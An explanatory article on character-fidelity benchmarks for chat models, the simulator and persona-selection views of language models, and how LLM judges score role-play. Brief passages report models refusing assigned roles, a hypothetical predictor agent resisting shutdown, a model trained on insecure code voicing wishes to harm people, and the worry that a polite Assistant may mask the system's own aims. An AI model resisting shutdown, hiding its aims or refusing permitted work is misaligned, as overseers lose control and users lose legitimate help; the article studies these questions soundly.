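# Role-play and character-fidelity benchmarks for chat models, and what they show about an underlying simulator

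## What does it mean to say that a simulator remains beneath a chat model?

A chat model is a language model that answers users in dialogue, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Most chat models will also play a character on request. If a user tells one to be Sherlock Holmes, it replies with brisk deductions instead of its usual courteous paragraphs. Researchers measure this ability with character-fidelity benchmarks, which assign a model a real or invented character and score how closely its output matches that character's knowledge, personality, values and voice.

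Before a language model becomes a chat model, it learns to continue text of every kind, by and about an enormous range of people. Some writers take the ability to play characters as a sign that the general imitator produced by this first training, the simulator, is still at work in the finished product. On their view, the helpful assistant users normally meet is one of the characters it produces, and Holmes would be another. What a benchmark could show about this depends on how developers make chat models and on what exactly the simulator claim asserts.

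### Predicting text and modelling people

Developers first pre-train a neural network on a vast corpus of books, web pages, code and forum threads, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the first n tokens. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A model with only this training is called a base model.

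The training objective makes no mention of people. But people wrote the corpus, and what somebody writes next depends on what they believe and what they are after. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a good predictor will therefore tend to work out, from the text so far, what sort of person is behind it. In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. When the text describes Pat as a physicist, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat expects the ball to land first, and the model goes on to explain why this is wrong. (The samples came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained further to follow instructions, so they illustrate the point better than they test it on a base model.)

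A toy experiment in the same paper isolates the effect. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one list of propositions, B-type authors believe a different list, and O-type authors believe both lists, including the contradictions between them. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them, without labelling the articles by author. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and 36% only with an O-type, close to the even split in the training data.

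A linear classifier could also recover the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy. That is about the best possible accuracy if each token is a proposition and the two lists are equally long and share no propositions. Under those assumptions, an O-type author draws all of its first five propositions from a single list one time in sixteen, and then looks exactly like an A-type or a B-type. Since a third of the authors are O-types, even a perfect classifier would be wrong about 2% of the time. Andreas also steered the network by starting it from the average internal state for A-type articles, which made it generate A-type propositions 89% of the time.

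So the network inferred who was writing, and that inference drove what it wrote. The beliefs expressed in each article were those of the author it was imitating. The network as a whole had no particular beliefs about its little world, since it would contradict in one article what it had asserted in the last.

Real text is messier, but Andreas found a similar pattern in earlier work by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted whether the star rating was high or low with 92% accuracy, though the network had never seen the ratings. Fixing the unit at one extreme or the other set the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

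Such a model infers what is usually called a persona, a character, real or invented, whose words and conduct the model can produce. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more tightly, as the set of hidden characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona under this definition, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. Personas are worth learning because they are stable, so a model that has identified the speaker can more easily predict the rest of the page.

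### How one persona becomes the default

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model has no personality of its own and adopts the style of whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. Developers can get it to act as an assistant by arranging the text so that a helpful reply is the most likely continuation. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

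Post-training makes the arrangement permanent. Developers train the base model further on example dialogues, on human or AI judgements of its answers, and on tasks with a reward for success, until it writes the assistant's part of the dialogue the way they want. The result is a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model. Its default persona is the Assistant, capitalised to distinguish the character from the product. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports some evidence that post-training sets the Assistant apart from the model's other personas, both in the model's internal representations and in its behaviour.

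A base model and a chat model can produce the same character in different ways. Suppose a base model receives the line "Holmes glanced at the visitor's boots and turned to me with a smile." It will likely continue the story, narration included, without being instructed to. Holmes might remark that the man has come up from Sussex by an early train, leaving Watson astonished and the visitor half rising from his chair. Now suppose a developer instructs a chat model to be Sherlock Holmes and stay in character, and a user asks what it makes of his boots. The reply may contain the same deduction, but it is in the first person and stops when Holmes has finished speaking. The chat model produces it by responding to an instruction, as post-training taught it to do.

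### The simulator and its characters

The idea that a model and its characters are different kinds of thing arose about as soon as models were good enough to suggest it. Shortly after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent and was more like "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) developed this idea into a theory in which a model trained to predict is a simulator, and the people and processes that appear in its text are simulacra, or simulated characters.

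janus's standing comparison is with physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course material, although those laws moved the pen. In the same way, a wrong answer or a wicked plan in a model's output belongs to the character that the prompt has set going. The simulator is the rule by which the text unfolds, and it will unfold a saint or a swindler equally well. janus called a general version of this the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents pursuing any goal at all, with any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power.

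janus thought that there was no player behind the roles, meaning an agent that cares only about role-playing well. We would expect an agent that valued accurate prediction to steer conversations toward easily predicted text, or to resist being switched off. Pre-training does not reinforce such behavior, because the network only scores existing text and generates none, so it cannot learn from the consequences of its outputs. This argument is a good one for base models, but it does not by itself extend to chat models, because reinforcement learning, a standard part of post-training, has the model generate answers and strengthens whatever earned a high score. janus also qualified the original claim, writing that GPT is a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning insofar as the network has really come to do what the prediction objective rewards, and not something else that happens to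 score well.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought the idea to academic readers and made it more precise in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compared a dialogue model to an improviser more than to an actor with a script, since it does not settle on one character in advance. When asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, the model does not choose one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. They argued that the model likewise keeps open a range of characters compatible with the conversation so far, and that each new line narrows the range. In their view, no true voice of the base model is hidden behind these characters, and "It is role-play all the way down." They took little comfort in this, because a character with access to email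 or a bank account can do real damage regardless of what is playing it.

That slogan has been repeated more widely than its original caveat. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they called the effect of later fine-tuning on their picture "unclear" and allowed that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the picture fully to ChatGPT. Alexander had supposed that training taught ChatGPT to stop being a simulator, but later concluded that "GPT can only simulate". On this view, punishing the model for playing bad characters makes it play good ones, until it only ever plays the helpful Assistant. In 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist wrote about the Assistant character in the essay *the void*. One reader, in the discussion of the essay, summarized its core insight as saying that developers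 started with a highly underspecified character, which was filled in partly by what people were saying about language models.

### The persona selection model

The fullest recent statement comes from three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, claim no originality for the idea and set out to give it a name and collect the evidence. They make two central claims:

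- During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text.
- Post-training refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, and it is mainly this persona that users of an AI assistant are dealing with.

*The persona selection model* also describes this in terms of probability. After pre-training, the model has a range of weighted hypotheses about the Assistant's character, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, a prompt x with a response y, serves as evidence. A hypothesis gains weight if the Assistant it describes would answer x with y, and loses weight otherwise. Taken literally, this is Bayes' rule, with the new weight of a hypothesis h proportional to its old weight times P(y | x, h). Several hypotheses still have weight after this training, so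 the conversation can still shift the model toward one version of the Assistant or another.

The scheme accounts for some odd results. When researchers train a model to insert security holes into code, it starts expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. On this account, the model in effect infers what sort of character would write such code and shifts its picture of the Assistant to match. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect without any dialogue in the training data. It describes fine-tuning models only on third-person stories about human characters, whose traits then appeared in the Assistant.

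Marks and colleagues claim less than Alexander did, and think the literal Bayesian reading is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities, that the Assistant need not be one coherent character, and that models sometimes fall out of character. Above all, they leave open whether the Assistant explains everything a chat model does. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, lists as uncertain whether post-training also gives the model goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether the account will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. One commenter on the LessWrong copy thought it would not, because enough reinforcement learning produces a system quite different from a text predictor, and it is then misleading to talk about the Assistant and the model as separate things. A reply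 suggested, as a compromise, that something descended from the Assistant might persist while resembling no persona in the training text, much as a bat's wing descends from an ancestral forelimb.

### The question about Holmes

The claim that a simulator remains beneath a chat model can mean two different things. It can mean that the chat model still has the knowledge and skill needed to produce many characters. Nobody disputes this, and any passable portrayal of Sherlock Holmes confirms it. Or it can mean that the chat model still works as a simulator, producing likely continuations without any aims of its own. In that case, any aims that appear in its output belong to the character it is playing, even when that character is the Assistant. "Residual simulator" refers to this second, stronger sense, which is the one in dispute.

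If a simulator remains beneath the chat model, the instruction to be Holmes is more text to condition on, and the model produces Holmes the same way it produces the Assistant. If none remains, post-training has turned the predictor into a system with settled dispositions of its own, and playing Holmes is one of its skills, much as a person can imitate voices while remaining themselves. Second-order simulation is an intermediate possibility, in which the model simulates the Assistant and the Assistant plays Holmes, perhaps with its own manners and scruples showing through. A convincing passage in Holmes's voice is compatible with all three accounts, so evidence has to come from cases where they predict different things.

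The answer matters for safety. If a system's aims belong only to its characters, then knowing which character is active and what it is like should let us predict most of what the system will do. But if the system has aims of its own, a well-behaved Assistant could be a poor guide to how the system will act when those aims differ from the Assistant's.

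## How do benchmarks turn character fidelity into a score?

To score how well a chat model plays Sherlock Holmes, a researcher gives it a description of Holmes and something to respond to. A grader marks the response against a rubric, which is a written statement of what earns each mark, and the researcher uses a rule to combine the marks into one score. The grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's output. Benchmarks differ mainly in what the tested model responds to, which may be a single question, the latest line of an existing dialogue, a conversation with a simulated user, or a whole scene to act out.

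### Asking a persona single questions

The simplest format is a list of questions with no follow-up. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to invent 200 personas, such as a 36-year-old environmental lawyer from Australia. For each persona, GPT-4o picked suitable settings from a list of 150, such as a wedding, a hackathon or a hiking trail, and wrote ten questions for each of five tasks, for a total of 10,000 questions. The tested model first receives a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's messages. The prompt names the persona and tells the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The model then answers the questions.

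The five tasks cover what the persona would do in a situation, why it did something, how it talks, whether it gets its own attributes right when asked, and how it responds to a provocative question on a sensitive topic. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, score each answer from 1 to 5 using the persona, the question and a rubric. For each mark, the rubric includes a sample answer that a model wrote for that persona and question. The PersonaScore is the mean of the five task scores, each of which averages the two judges' marks. When the Australian lawyer had to speak in court, Llama-2-13B earned 4.5, apparently for mentioning indigenous peoples and using Australian colloquialisms. Two other models gave competent but less tailored answers and earned 4.0.

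The format dates from 2024, but Samuel and colleagues later added newer models. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 4.51. GPT-4.1 scored 4.49, the same as Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest average, 3.64, but its scores varied widely between tasks. It scored only 2.47 on explaining the persona's actions, because it often refused the role and pointed out that it was an AI without personal experience. It scored 4.94 on the provocative questions, but that task rewards civil answers whoever the persona is, so a fifth of the PersonaScore measures civility more than fidelity.

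The judges can also check an answer only against the description. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that a model can keep up a persona's voice without ever correctly predicting what the person described would decide. Invented personas have no real decisions to compare against, so "what the lawyer would do" means what two language models treat as plausible for such a lawyer.

### Continuing a fixed dialogue

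A second format gives the model a conversation already under way. CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark that Tu and colleagues released in 2024, is an early example. It has 1,785 dialogues from novels and scripts, covers 77 characters and scores replies on 13 metrics. CharacterBench (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to 3,956 characters, including celebrities, therapists, animals and fortune tellers, and scores replies on 11 dimensions.

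In their notation, the model receives the character's profile P, the dialogue so far C and the user's latest line uₙ, and produces the reply yₙ = LLM(P, C ⊕ uₙ), where ⊕ appends the line to the dialogue. The grader marks only yₙ. The character's earlier replies in C came from human role-players, literary works, or whichever model was playing the character when the researchers collected the dialogue.

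One reply usually reveals very little about a character. If a user remarks "You must have sacrificed a lot" and the character answers that it was worth it, the reply shows the character's view of sacrifice but nothing about its knowledge or memory. Zhou and colleagues call dimensions like these sparse, because most replies contain no evidence about them, and they write questions to test them directly. If the profile places a character in seventeenth-century England, the user asks whether the character is familiar with computers, and a reply that begins "Of course" fails. Other dimensions, such as how human the reply sounds, are dense, because any reply can show them. The user's next line from the original conversation is enough to test these.

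For factual questions about celebrities, the researchers give the model a short profile but withhold the detailed biography that contains the answer, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. On this dimension, the 2024 generation of models scored between 2.0 and 2.7 out of 5 in English, while every model scored at least 4.5 on the two morality dimensions. Claude 3 Opus had the highest overall average in English, at 3.88.

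Two human annotators scored each of the 22,859 replies, and a third scored it if they disagreed. Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model, CharacterJudge, to reproduce those scores. It receives the profile, the dialogue, the reply and, for sparse dimensions, the fact the question targeted. It generates ten scores, and the most common one becomes the final score. The researchers convert all the dimensions to a five-point scale before averaging them.

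A benchmark can be unfair even if it gives every model the same dialogue, because the dialogue affects what the models write. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. They took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds, kept the user's lines and the plot, and rewrote only the character's earlier replies, making them vivid and specific in one version and flat and repetitive in the other. Four chat models then wrote the next reply at various points. Their replies averaged 4.64 out of 5 after the vivid version and 4.30 after the flat one. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.57 lower after the flat version, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.10 lower.

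Zhu and colleagues tested whether the surrounding prose had affected the judge's scores by swapping the histories it read while leaving the replies unchanged. On average, the same reply scored slightly lower after a vivid history, so the gap came from the replies themselves. The models wrote better after good writing and worse after bad, as a text predictor would, but a person asked to continue someone else's half-finished scene might do the same.

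### Talking to a simulated user

One remedy is to let the tested model hold the whole conversation itself, as *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) does. It assigns three roles to language models, and the models in two of them talk to each other. The player, the model under test, receives only a character card. The interrogator, GPT-4o Mini, plays the user and receives only a description of the situation, because people who chat with a character don't usually have its full profile. Pairing eight characters with eight situations gives 64 conversations, and some of the situations are attempts to make the player misbehave.

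Two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, mark each of the player's turns from 1 to 5 for staying in character, being entertaining and writing fluently. The score is the average of these marks, so staying in character accounts for only a third of it. Refusals appear in a separate column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the English table with 4.65 even though 28% of its conversations contained a refusal.

Gusev also lowered the scores of models that wrote unusually long messages, because both people and language models tend to favour longer text. This changed the order at the top. Claude 3 Opus had the highest raw average in the English top ten, 4.71, but its messages were about two and a half times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and the adjustment lowered its score to 4.56.

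*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang et al., 2025) uses a format between a fixed dialogue and a live one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the user's lines in advance for 80 characters, some so abstract that they have no name. The tested model writes all the character's replies, so none of the earlier replies in the dialogue come from another writer. But the user can't react to those replies, because the next line is already written. Each long dialogue has about 20 user lines, combined from blocks with different purposes. In one block the user asks about the character's past, and in another the user asks questions like "Which company developed you?" to see whether the character will admit to being an AI.

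RMTBench uses a single judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score seven dimensions. Four apply throughout: expressing emotion, understanding the user's emotion, moving the plot along and understanding the character. Three apply only where the user's lines call for them: hiding that the model is an AI, handling offensive or unsafe requests and remembering the user's preferences. When Xiang and colleagues tested models in early 2025, closed models averaged 78.5 in English and open-weight models averaged 70.7. Qwen2.5-Max scored highest on most dimensions.

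PALATE, which Zhu and colleagues built in 2026 to avoid borrowed histories, comes closest to simulating a realistic user. Five volunteers each chatted with characters for about a thousand turns and rated the replies. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a Qwen model on each volunteer's messages. To test the copies, they showed a judge a volunteer's real message beside a simulated one and asked which was human. The judge chose wrongly 56% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When the researchers instead instructed a chat model to play the user, without training it on the volunteer's messages, the judge was wrong only 18% of the time. Chat models given only instructions tend to write the user's lines as if narrating a story.

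In a PALATE conversation, the tested model receives a character card and instructions never to step out of character or disclose that it is an AI. The character speaks first, the simulated user answers, and nobody else directs the plot. The simulated user can end the conversation by producing a marker. Five simulated users, ten characters, 16 models and two attempts at each combination produce 1,600 conversations.

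GPT-5.5 scores sampled replies for general quality and each whole conversation for qualities such as stability of character, memory and plot. It also estimates how satisfied the user would be, based on a reply, the user's next message and a rubric built from that volunteer's past ratings. The combined score is the mean of the three results, converted to a scale of 100. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 4.73 for single replies, 4.18 for whole conversations and 3.85 for satisfaction, for a combined score of 85.06. The table shows selected results, with the score for stability of character listed separately.

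| Model | Stability of character | Whole conversation | Single replies | User satisfaction | Combined (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.86 | 4.18 | 4.73 | 3.85 | 85.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.71 | 4.32 | 4.57 | 3.83 | 84.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 4.53 | 3.85 | 81.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.38 | 2.67 | 3.39 | 3.18 | 61.55 |
| CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B | 3.09 | 2.23 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 54.64 |

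Grok 4.3 kept its characters slightly more stable than Claude Opus 4.8 did, yet its combined score was 20 points lower. It lost the most on plot (1.71) and variety (1.43). A character who says much the same thing for twenty turns is consistent but dull. The separate dimension scores are therefore a better guide to character fidelity than the combined score.

Scores also depend on the user's taste, and no model scored highest with all five users. Qwen3-Max had the first user's highest score, 4.37, but only 2.83 from the fourth, who preferred restraint and close attention to facts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that five people are a small panel, and those people never ranked all 16 models themselves.

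### Acting out a scene from a novel

Conversation with one user leaves out much of what characters do in fiction, where they interact with each other. CoSER, released in 2025, tests these interactions with scenes from novels. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, count more than 17,700 characters in its data and compare its test format, given-circumstance acting, to an actor's immersion in a part. The model receives a scene's setting, the characters' profiles and what each character wants, then plays the characters in turn until the scene ends. An LLM judge compares the result with the scene in the book and lists the flaws.

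Comparing a scene with the book gives the judge a firmer standard than a description does, since the novelist has already decided what the characters would do. But a good scene may lose points for taking a turn the novelist never thought of, and a model may score well because the book was in its training data.

*PersonaArena* (2026) uses acted scenes that are not based on a novel. It draws personas from a bank of 1,000 user profiles, and the tested model plays only the protagonist. Qwen3-32B plays all the other characters and simulates the environment, so every tested model interacts with the same partner. Three judge models score the result, and a fourth resolves large disagreements.

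*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Moral RolePlay benchmark, which takes its scenes from CoSER and, like CoSER, has a judge list flaws. The benchmark covers 800 characters, from moral paragons to villains. Its prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor who will portray the character, then supplies a profile and the scene. PersonaGym's prompt tells the model that it *is* the persona. When Yi and colleagues compared the two kinds of wording, average scores differed by no more than 0.06, although the difference in wording sounds important for the question of whether the Assistant is playing a part or the model is producing the character directly.

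The judge gives each inconsistency a severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe), and a formula turns these into a score for the character:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of all the severities, Dₘ is the worst single one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. Suppose a model plays Holmes for eight turns and the judge finds three flaws. Holmes overlooks an obvious clue (severity 3), gushes over a client (2) and uses a slightly modern phrase (1). Then D = 6, Dₘ = 3 and T = 8, and the score is

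S = 5 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.1 × 3 + 0.15 × 8 = 5 − 3 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 2.9.

Without the last term, Holmes would score 1.7, so the length bonus makes up more than a third of his score. With the same three mistakes, he would score 2.3 over four turns and 4.1 over sixteen.

The bonus exists because a character who talks more has more chances to slip. Each turn adds 0.15 and each point of severity subtracts 0.5, so the two cancel at 0.3 points of severity per turn. A model that stays below that rate gains by talking more. Our Holmes averages 0.75 points of severity per turn. If the scene went on for another eight turns at that rate, with no flaw worse than the first, D would rise to 12 and the score would fall to 1.1. The formula as printed also has no ceiling, so a flawless Holmes with ten turns would score 6.5 on what looks like a five-point scale.

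Two real examples show where the deductions come from. In a scene from a fantasy novel, a scheming queen named Maeve tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. When Claude Opus 4.1 played her, the judge deducted 5 points because she gave away the location of a key, which contradicted her manipulative nature, and 3 more because she later started snarling. When GLM-4.6 played her, the judge deducted 4 points for one reckless provocation. Before any length bonus, the formula gives Claude 0.5 and GLM 2.6. Claude would have needed 14 more turns than GLM for the bonus to close that gap.

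GLM-4.6 had the highest average in the whole test, 3.17, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.10. The top models in PersonaGym and PingPong score above 4.5, but those scores aren't comparable with these because the judging differs. A judge rating how good an answer is against a rubric will mostly give it a 4 or 5, while the judge in this test looks for flaws and finds some, which lowers the score.

Rankings do not carry over from one format to another either. Wang and colleagues report that CoSER-70B, a model trained on CoSER's data, was 93% accurate on LifeChoice, which tests whether a model can pick the decision a character makes in a novel. But CoSER-70B came last of the 16 models in PALATE's live conversations.

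### What each format can reach

Benchmarks divide character fidelity in different ways, but five dimensions recur: the character's knowledge, personality, values, and voice, and whether the model stays in the role at all. Benchmark formats differ widely in how much evidence they give a grader about each dimension.

| | Single question | Fixed dialogue | Live conversation | Acted scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
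| Knowledge | Good, if the question targets it | Good, if the question targets it | Only what the user happens to raise | Only what the scene calls for |
| Personality | Traits the persona reports or shows in one answer | Traits visible in one reply | Traits over many turns | Traits in dealings with other characters |
| Values | Stated choices and reasons | One reply to a provocation | Responses to a user who keeps pushing | Conduct when something is at stake |
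| Voice | One answer at a time | One reply, coloured by the earlier lines | Whether the voice lasts | Whether several characters sound different |
| Staying in role | Refusals | Refusals and slips in one reply | Slips that come late or under pressure | Slips in the course of a scene |

Some of these have more specialised tests. For example, TimeChara and CHARM test the limits of a character's knowledge, and InCharacter interviews the character using psychological questionnaires.

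Values are the hardest dimension to interpret, because some benchmarks reward a model for expressing the character's values and others for behaving decently whatever the character is like. Suppose a model plays a cruel young king who answers a commoner's insult with patience and good humour. Moral RolePlay's judge should deduct points, since the profile describes a cruel man. One of CharacterBench's two morality dimensions adds immoral traits to the profile and rewards the model for behaving well anyway, so the same answer would earn full marks there. PersonaGym also gives credit for decent conduct in response to provocative questions, as does RMTBench for offensive ones. Decent conduct is a sensible thing to want from a product. But if the Assistant's manners show through the king's, some benchmarks will record a failure of role-play and others a success, and an average over all the dimensions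 may not show the effect.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about base models, the models that post-training starts from. Gusev tested only chat versions of models, and the open models in *PersonaArena* were all instruction-tuned, so these leaderboards rank chat models against each other without scoring the same networks before post-training. A practical reason for leaving base models out is that, given a character card and a greeting, they may well write the user's lines too.

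## Can the scores be trusted?

Nearly every score in these benchmarks comes from an LLM judge. If one model gets 4.51 and another 4.49, the difference is meaningful only if the judge's ratings roughly match those of a careful human reader. Even with a good judge, the scores could measure the wrong thing, because the tested model may have already learned about the character from its training text, or the profile may have too little detail to distinguish a faithful reply from an unfaithful one.

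### How well judges agree with people

The usual check is to have people score some of the same replies and calculate how well their scores correlate with the benchmark's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Gusev did this for PingPong with five annotators and 250 English samples. The average of the two judges correlated with the average annotator at 0.65 for entertainment but only 0.46 for staying in character. In Russian, with 265 samples, the figures were 0.62 and 0.44.

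People don't agree very well about this either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was only 0.25 for the English marks. Disagreement among people limits how closely any judge can match them, so a judge's agreement with people needs to be compared with people's agreement with each other.

Some newer judges do well by that comparison. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's marks on 200 role-play queries correlated with two annotators' marks at 0.82 and 0.84, and the annotators' marks correlated with each other at 0.88. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether models keep to written role specifications, which is a more rule-bound task than playing Holmes. GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 76.1% of ratings there, and people agreed with each other on 77.0%. For clear breaches of the role, both figures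 were about 91%.

Judges also do well when they compare models of very different quality. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), the judge's preference matched the majority of three annotators in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the aspect of character, but the pairs included Gemini 3.1 Pro against the much older GPT-4o. Judges do worse when the replies are closer in quality. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of replies to the same role-play prompt, after human annotators had decided which reply was better. GPT-5 picked the better reply 68% of the time and GPT-4o 69%, while guessing would get 50%.

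Disagreement among reasonable people must explain some of those errors, but not all. *CPO* (2025) had five annotators each label 200 pairs of dialogues. The best of three judges, DeepSeek-R1, matched the annotators on only 73.9% of the pairs where all five agreed.

A benchmark averages hundreds of marks, so random errors largely cancel out and a leaderboard can be more reliable than any single mark. Averaging doesn't remove biases, because they push every mark in the same direction.

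### Biases in the judge

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that judges can change their verdict when the order of two answers changes, and that they can favour longer answers, certain styles of presentation, and answers from related models. Researchers can correct for some of these biases, as Gusev did for length. They can also run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

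A judge's preference for related models is harder to rule out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in PingPong while serving as one of its two judges, though GPT-4o, the other judge, came only tenth in English. GPT-5.4 came first in PALATE with GPT-5.5 as the judge. These are strong models, so neither result proves favouritism, but adding a second judge from another company would be an easy test. In *From Facts to Insights*, the second judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave average scores that differed from GPT-5.1's by less than 0.04 and ranked the systems in the same order.

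Fluency may distort character-fidelity scores the most, because chat models almost always write fluently. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that judges asked for one overall score often gave high scores to replies that suited the conversation but not the character.

A test of speaker recognition suggests one reason. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a two-line exchange from a novel, script or video and asked who spoke the second line. In one exchange, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and someone replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance and Ron 10%, because the reply sounded too measured for Ron. It missed the plain clue in Harry's thoughts, which pointed to Ron.

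The best model in that test was right 68.8% of the time, while 20 people averaged 90.8% on 50 items each. The true gap is uncertain, because the researchers kept only items that were difficult for another model, Qwen-max, and gave people items that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. A judge also normally knows who is speaking, but if it recognises Ron mainly by his tone, it may mark down a sensible remark that Ron really made.

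Scores for villains are especially hard to trust because the judge is usually a chat model with the same kind of safety training as the models it marks. It might mark down a convincingly cruel speech for its cruelty, which would make models look worse at villains than they are, or fail to penalize a villain who has become too polite, which would make them look better. Yi and colleagues report lower scores for villains than for heroes but no human check of their judge, so the judge may have produced some of that gap. Researchers could test this by having people who know the novels mark a sample of heroes and villains, then checking whether the judge's errors differ between the two.

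### What training a judge improves

Developers can also train a judge on human marks. Zhou and colleagues trained CharacterJudge, the judge for CharacterBench, on 19,609 marked replies. On 3,250 others, its marks correlated with human marks at 0.68 in Chinese and 0.64 in English. GLM-4, the best judge that worked from instructions alone, reached 0.48 and 0.47. CharacterJudge did equally well on characters absent from its training data.

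Much of this accuracy depends on telling the judge what to look for. On questions about the character's memory of the conversation, CharacterJudge's English correlation with human marks was 0.81 when it received the relevant fact, compared with 0.33 for a version that did not. Training gave CharacterJudge its largest advantage over the other judges on qualities that have no answer key, such as how human a reply sounds. Its English correlation on that quality was 0.53, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4o, but this still leaves most of the variation in human marks unexplained.

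CharacterJudge was trained and tested on replies from the same seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. Its validation therefore covers new characters but not the prose of newer models.

Ding and colleagues show how much a judge's training data can matter. Their trained judge, RoleRM, picked the better reply 88% of the time, though the test data was collected and annotated much like its training data. Its lowest score, 80%, was for role consistency. CharacterRM, the judge trained for CharacterEval, scored 61% on the same test and only 56% on role consistency, barely better than guessing. It may do better on the Chinese dialogues it was built for. Training a model for role-play doesn't seem to make it a better judge either. In *PersonaEval*, two models that ByteDance had trained for role-play were worse at recognising speakers than the general models they came from.

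### Remembering a famous character

A model that plays Sherlock Holmes well may be drawing on the profile in its prompt or on the Holmes stories and imitations in its training text. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) tried to separate the two by replacing the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt. They restored the real name before scoring so that the placeholder would not influence the grader.

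CharacterRM scored three models playing CharacterEval's 77 characters. The table gives each model's average score, from 1 to 5, for character consistency and for one of its five components, how well the character's behaviour fits the persona.

| Model | Average, named | Average, anonymous | Behaviour, named | Behaviour, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | 3.787 | 3.783 |
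| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | 3.266 | 3.205 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | 2.839 | 2.607 |

Only GPT-4o's average fell by a statistically significant amount, and Llama's rose very slightly. On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini compared the named and anonymous replies and preferred the named ones more often. Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results may have benefited from models' memory of famous characters. That seems right, but the effect on CharacterEval is small, and the grader is the one that scored 56% on role consistency in Ding and colleagues' test. The study's human raters compared other conditions, so only automatic graders compared the named and anonymous replies.

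GPT-4o's score for accurate knowledge barely moved, from 3.03 to 2.99, which is surprising for a model that has lost access to its memories. The significant drops were in behaviour and manner of speech. Perhaps the profiles already contained the facts the questions needed, and GPT-4o mainly used the name to infer how such a person behaves and speaks.

The anonymization was also weak, because Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character being played. A profile of Holmes would still mention Watson. In one of their examples, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy about a flying lesson, and her question mentions Potter, Quidditch and Gryffindor. The model playing the unnamed character answers with the word "mudblood", an insult from the Harry Potter books, so it very likely recognized the setting.

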